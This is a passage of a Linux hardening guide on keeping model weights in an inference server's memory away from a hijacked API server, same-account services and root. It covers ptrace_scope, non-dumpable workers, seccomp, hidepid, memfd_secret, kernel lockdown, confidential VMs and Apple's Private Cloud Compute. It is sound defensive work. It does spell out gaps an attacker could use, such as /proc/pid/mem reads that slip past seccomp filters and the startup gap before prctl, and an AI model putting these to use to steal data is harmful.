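Without CAP_SYS_PTRACE, a monitoring agent or profiler must pass the ID and dumpability checks. Removing the capability doesn't stop a hijacked API server that runs under the same account as the workers, because that server doesn't need the capability to read their memory.

A process with user ID 0 normally regains its capabilities when it starts a new program, so the operator has to remove CAP_SYS_PTRACE from the process's bounding set too. Docker does this for containers by default. For a systemd service, the operator can use the CapabilityBoundingSet option.

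Profilers then can't inspect other accounts' processes, and PyTorch workers in a Docker container may be unable to share GPU memory.

### Raising ptrace_scope to 2 or 3

Mode 2 stops the hijacked API server from using the four interfaces on the workers, even though it is their ancestor, and the operator doesn't have to change the server's code. Mode 3 also stops root from using the interfaces.

In mode 2, debuggers and profilers need CAP_SYS_PTRACE, and workers without it can't copy from one another with process_vm_readv. In mode 3, these tools fail for everyone until the machine reboots. Engineers also lose two files that help explain why a worker has stopped responding: /proc/pid/stack, which shows the chain of kernel functions a process is in, and /proc/pid/syscall, which shows the system call it is making. In the Linux kernel source, both files require attach-level permission. The less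 detailed /proc/pid/wchan still works because it needs only read-level permission.

Neither mode restricts read-level requests, which probably include requests for a GPU checkpoint. Neither stops the kernel from writing a core file after a crash.

### Making the workers non-dumpable

The kernel denies same-user callers both read-level and attach-level access to a non-dumpable worker, including the read-level requests that Yama leaves open. The worker also produces no core file when it crashes, according to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026). Root and other holders of CAP_SYS_PTRACE can still read its memory.

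Each worker has to apply this setting by calling prctl itself. An operator can't apply it from a launch script, because starting a program normally resets the dumpable value to 1. Kerrisk, who maintained the Linux manual pages at the time, explained this reset in a message about the manual.

That leaves a short gap at startup. A process that opens the worker's /proc/pid/mem before the prctl call can still read any weights the worker loads later. A separate account or ptrace_scope 2 closes the gap, because both apply as soon as the program starts.

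The setting also makes root the owner of the worker's files under /proc, so monitoring tools that run under the worker's account may stop working. It prevents PyTorch workers from using pidfd_getfd on one another and leaves engineers with no core file to examine after a crash.

### Filtering system calls

An operator can use seccomp to block ptrace, process_vm_readv and pidfd_getfd in the API server. The filter applies to the process that makes the calls, even if that process runs as root, and its children inherit it. If the workers need any of these calls, the API server has to start them before it installs the filter.

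A seccomp filter that blocks ptrace and process_vm_readv doesn't prevent reads through /proc/pid/mem. The filter receives the number of each system call and the raw values of its arguments. When a program opens a file, the path argument is the address where the program has stored the path, and the filter can't read the text there, so it can't single out /proc/pid/mem. Once the file is open, the caller copies the memory with the ordinary read call, and blocking all file reads would stop almost any program.

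An operator can block this access with Landlock, an AppArmor profile, a separate account or Yama. Separate containers also work, because each normally has its own PID namespace and view of /proc.

Long filters also risk crashing the application. ArchWiki, the documentation site of the Arch Linux distribution, warns that this can happen, possibly at a bad moment, if systemd's SystemCallFilter leaves out a single necessary call. A short list of forbidden calls is less risky than a list of permitted ones.

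### Hiding processes in /proc

The hidepid option controls access to the process directories under /proc. The Linux man page *proc(5)* describes three values. With 0, the default, everyone can enter every process's directory. With 1, users can enter only their own processes' directories, and with 2 they also can't see the others.

For hidepid values 1 and 2, the kernel uses a read-level ptrace check, so the option hides a non-dumpable worker from an API server under the same account but doesn't hide a dumpable one. It has no effect on process_vm_readv, and a caller can learn that a PID exists in other ways. The option mainly stops other accounts from seeing command lines and which programs are running, information an attacker would want before choosing a target.

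Monitoring tools that list every process stop working under hidepid unless the operator exempts them. The gid option exempts one group from values 1 and 2. The newer value 4 shows only the processes that the caller could inspect, and gid has no effect with it because the kernel applies the ptrace check before it checks the group.

Different services can have different /proc settings. Biederman merged a change that gave each mounted copy of /proc its own options. Previously, a new setting on one copy changed the others too. systemd uses this for its ProtectProc option. *systemd Service Hardening*, from the documentation for the security-focused operating system platform Ghaf, lists the option's values, including "invisible", which hides other users' processes from the service.

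### Secret memory

The defences so far restrict which processes may read a worker's memory. The memfd_secret system call instead creates memory that the kernel won't read on behalf of any other process, whatever its privileges.

A program calls memfd_secret to get a file descriptor and maps the file into its address space. According to Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)*, the kernel removes the pages from its own page tables, and only processes that hold the descriptor can map them. The kernel function that looks up another process's pages also returns an error for this kind of mapping, with no exception for root, as the Linux kernel source shows. So reads through ptrace, process_vm_readv and /proc/pid/mem all fail, and gcore can't copy the pages either.

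A caller that can attach to the worker can still get around this protection by controlling the worker, whose own instructions can read the memory. The caller could also copy the descriptor with pidfd_getfd, so a server should close the descriptor once the mapping exists. The manual describes the feature as making theft much harder, but gives no complete guarantee that the kernel can never reach the pages.

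#### GPU transfers

A GPU normally copies from host memory that the driver has pinned in place for the transfer. In the 2024 version of NVIDIA's open driver, *os-mlock.c* pins a program's memory by calling the kernel's standard page-pinning code. That code rejects secret memory, and the driver then returns an "invalid address" error. Direct GPU transfers from secret memory should therefore fail, although this is a deduction from the driver and kernel source code, not a test result.

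Two other cases support this. The vLLM forum thread *cudaMallocHost issues* describes a bug in Linux 6.11's page-pinning code that stopped CUDA from allocating more than 2 GB of pinned memory at once, so CUDA depends on that code. In an exchange with Christopherson (2024), James Gowans of Amazon reported that secret memory also didn't work as ordinary guest memory for virtual machines, because the kernel had deliberately disabled pinning for it. He added that it seemed to work if a program had already touched the pages. Christopherson replied that this shouldn't happen, so anyone who relies on the refusal should test it on their own kernel.

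A worker could still get weights from secret memory to a GPU by copying them through a small ordinary buffer. With a 64 MB buffer, a 35 GB shard would take about 550 refills. The extra copy would slow loading, and a caller with permission could read whatever was in the buffer at the time. Once the weights were on the GPU, a checkpoint would copy them back into ordinary host memory, which memfd_secret doesn't protect.

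#### What secret memory costs

The kernel can't move secret memory or swap it to disk. Secret memory also counts towards the process's limit on locked memory, RLIMIT_MEMLOCK. That limit is often only a few megabytes, so each worker in the example would need it raised to at least 35 GB. The machine can't hibernate while any program uses secret memory.

Because memfd_secret removes pages from the kernel's page tables, it can also split the large pages the kernel uses to map physical memory. Mike Rapoport acknowledged in the change that introduced memfd_secret, in *linux/mm/secretmem.c*, that this affects performance, but he cited a report that found no compelling evidence for always using the largest page size. Linux has had memfd_secret since version 5.14 and has enabled it by default since 6.5.

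Secret memory support slows some programs that don't use it. In April 2026, John Hubbard of NVIDIA reported that kernels built with this support took a slower path when pinning certain drivers' pages. Some direct transfers between devices ran at about half their former speed. Hubbard proposed a fix, which David Hildenbrand and other developers were still discussing in mid-May.

The manual and Rapoport disagree about how a server could load data into secret memory. The manual says a program can't pass a pointer to that memory into a system call, but Rapoport wrote that the kernel can still copy data to and from it during system calls made by the process that owns it. If Rapoport is right, a worker can read a file straight into secret memory.

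On most servers, secret memory is better suited to the key that decrypts the model files than to the weights, because the key is only a few dozen bytes and the GPU never has to read it.

### What root can still do

Even in mode 3, root can access a worker's memory through the kernel by loading a kernel module, opening device files that expose memory, using kprobes or BPF programs, starting another kernel, or hibernating the machine.

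Linux's lockdown feature, added in version 5.4, restricts all of these. The Linux man page *kernel_lockdown(7)* says it turns on automatically on machines that start in Secure Boot mode. The kernel then loads only modules with a valid signature. When a process tries to use a restricted feature, the kernel logs a message naming the process and the feature. An operator can set an alert for these messages.

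Lockdown has two levels, and only the stricter one, confidentiality, protects against reading. The integrity level is meant to stop root from changing the kernel. The confidentiality level also restricts /proc/kcore, kprobes, BPF reads of kernel memory, tracefs and unsafe uses of perf, according to an excerpt of the Linux kernel source. An operator should check the current level in /sys/kernel/security/lockdown, because a machine with Secure Boot may use only the integrity level.

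Lockdown's confidentiality level breaks many tracing and performance tools. Either level also requires a signed GPU driver, and the signing key must not stay on the server, where root could use it to sign another module. An operator can instead disable all further module loading until the next reboot by setting kernel.modules_disabled to 1 after the GPU driver has loaded.

Lockdown doesn't restrict ptrace, so it complements mode 3 but doesn't replace it. With both in place, root can still read the model files and any decryption key on disk, change the server's software and restart it, or reboot the machine with weaker settings. Restarts interrupt service, so an operator is more likely to notice them than a silent memory read.

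### Confidential virtual machines

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host doesn't have, so the host can't read it. The processor decrypts the memory for code running inside the guest, where the guest's kernel still controls access between processes. Root in the guest can therefore read a worker's memory just as root on a physical machine can. Yama, lockdown and separate accounts are as useful in the guest as anywhere else.

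The technology can still help indirectly, because a separate service can check a cryptographic measurement of the software the guest started with before releasing the key to the model files. The model's owner can refuse to release the key unless the guest image has no remote login and sets ptrace_scope to 3 at startup. The measurement covers only how the guest started, so it doesn't rule out a later break-in.

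### Servers without shells or debuggers

Apple took this idea further in Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 to run AI models on requests from its devices. Apple built it to protect users' data, but the design limits access to everything in memory, including model weights.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with no remote shell, interactive debugger or general-purpose logging. Nobody can turn on a developer mode, and staff receive only a fixed set of metrics and log entries that Apple has reviewed in advance. Apple reasons that emergency access is very hard to limit while someone is using it. An administrator who copies data from a live server during an outage may take users' data by accident, and criminals try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access.

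Removing the tools alone would achieve little. The four interfaces rely on the kernel, so an intruder on a Linux server without gcore could bring another program that does the same job. Apple prevents this with code signing, which restricts its servers to code that Apple has signed and approved for them. A Linux operator who removes shells and debuggers should therefore also set ptrace_scope to 3 and limit which programs can run.

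Apple has since extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel's confidential computing technology. Apple writes in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine. It also bans privileged access to both the host and guest operating systems. A dedicated process in its own namespace does the first parsing of each request, and a separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys. Both measures would also help on an inference server.

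These are Apple's own descriptions, but the company publishes its server software so that outside researchers can check it. The Google Cloud version was due to gain the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview.

The drawback is that engineers can't investigate a fault on the live machine. They have to reproduce it elsewhere, ideally with a model that isn't secret.

### Defences and callers compared

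The table covers a server whose weights are in host memory and whose processes all initially share one account. "Root" means a process with full root privileges, running on the same kernel as the workers.

| Defence | Hijacked API server | Unrelated service, same account | Root | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account for the workers | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Custom launch, shared sockets |
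| CAP_SYS_PTRACE removed from other processes | No effect | No effect | Stops only programs without other root powers | Profiling across accounts |
| ptrace_scope 2 | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Debugging without root, some data sharing between workers |
| ptrace_scope 3 | Stops it | Stops it | Stops the four interfaces | All live debugging until a reboot |
| Non-dumpable workers | Stops it after the prctl call | Stops it after the prctl call | No effect | Core files, some GPU memory sharing |
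| Filter on ptrace and process_vm_readv | Leaves /proc/pid/mem open | Leaves /proc/pid/mem open | Leaves /proc/pid/mem open | Crashes if a program needs a blocked call |
| Landlock on the API server | Stops it | No effect | No effect | A change to the server's code |
| hidepid=2 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Monitoring tools need an exemption |
| memfd_secret | Stops direct reads | Stops direct reads | Stops direct reads | No direct GPU transfers, locked memory |
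| Lockdown, confidentiality level | No effect | No effect | Closes routes through the kernel | Signed drivers, fewer tracing tools |
| Confidential virtual machine | No effect | No effect | Stops the host's root, not the guest's | Special hardware, key service |

The hidepid row shows no effect because both ordinary callers share the workers' account. The option hides the workers from other accounts.

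### A configuration for the example server

If the four-GPU server runs in production and nobody needs to debug it live, the operator can run the API server in one container as user 2000, and the engine core and workers in another as user 2001. The containers share only a directory for the sockets, so the API server has neither the right user ID nor a PID it can use to target a worker.

The order matters, because restrictions don't cancel descriptors that another process has already opened:

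1. At startup, the machine loads the signed GPU driver, enters lockdown at the confidentiality level and turns off further module loading.
2. Before any container starts, it sets ptrace_scope to 3 and mounts /proc with hidepid=2. It also gives only user 2001 access to the GPU device files.
3. Both containers start without CAP_SYS_PTRACE, CAP_SETUID, CAP_SETGID or --privileged, and with Docker's default filter on. The operator turns off PyTorch's expandable_segments, Python's remote debugging and GPU core dumps.
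4. Each worker makes itself non-dumpable, and only then decrypts and loads its shard. It gets any access tokens from a file that only user 2001 can read, and not from environment variables.
5. The API server starts accepting requests after the workers have loaded.

If the API server can't run under a separate account from the workers, setting ptrace_scope to 3 still stops a hijacked API server from reading their memory. Making the workers non-dumpable matters more in this case, because it also blocks the read-level requests that a process running as the same user could otherwise make.

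On development machines, the operator can use mode 1 or 2 and a model that isn't secret.

Before loading the real weights, the operator can test the settings with a small public model. Running gcore on a worker should fail from both accounts and as root. Running py-spy in nonblocking mode should also fail. This second test checks process_vm_readv separately from ptrace.
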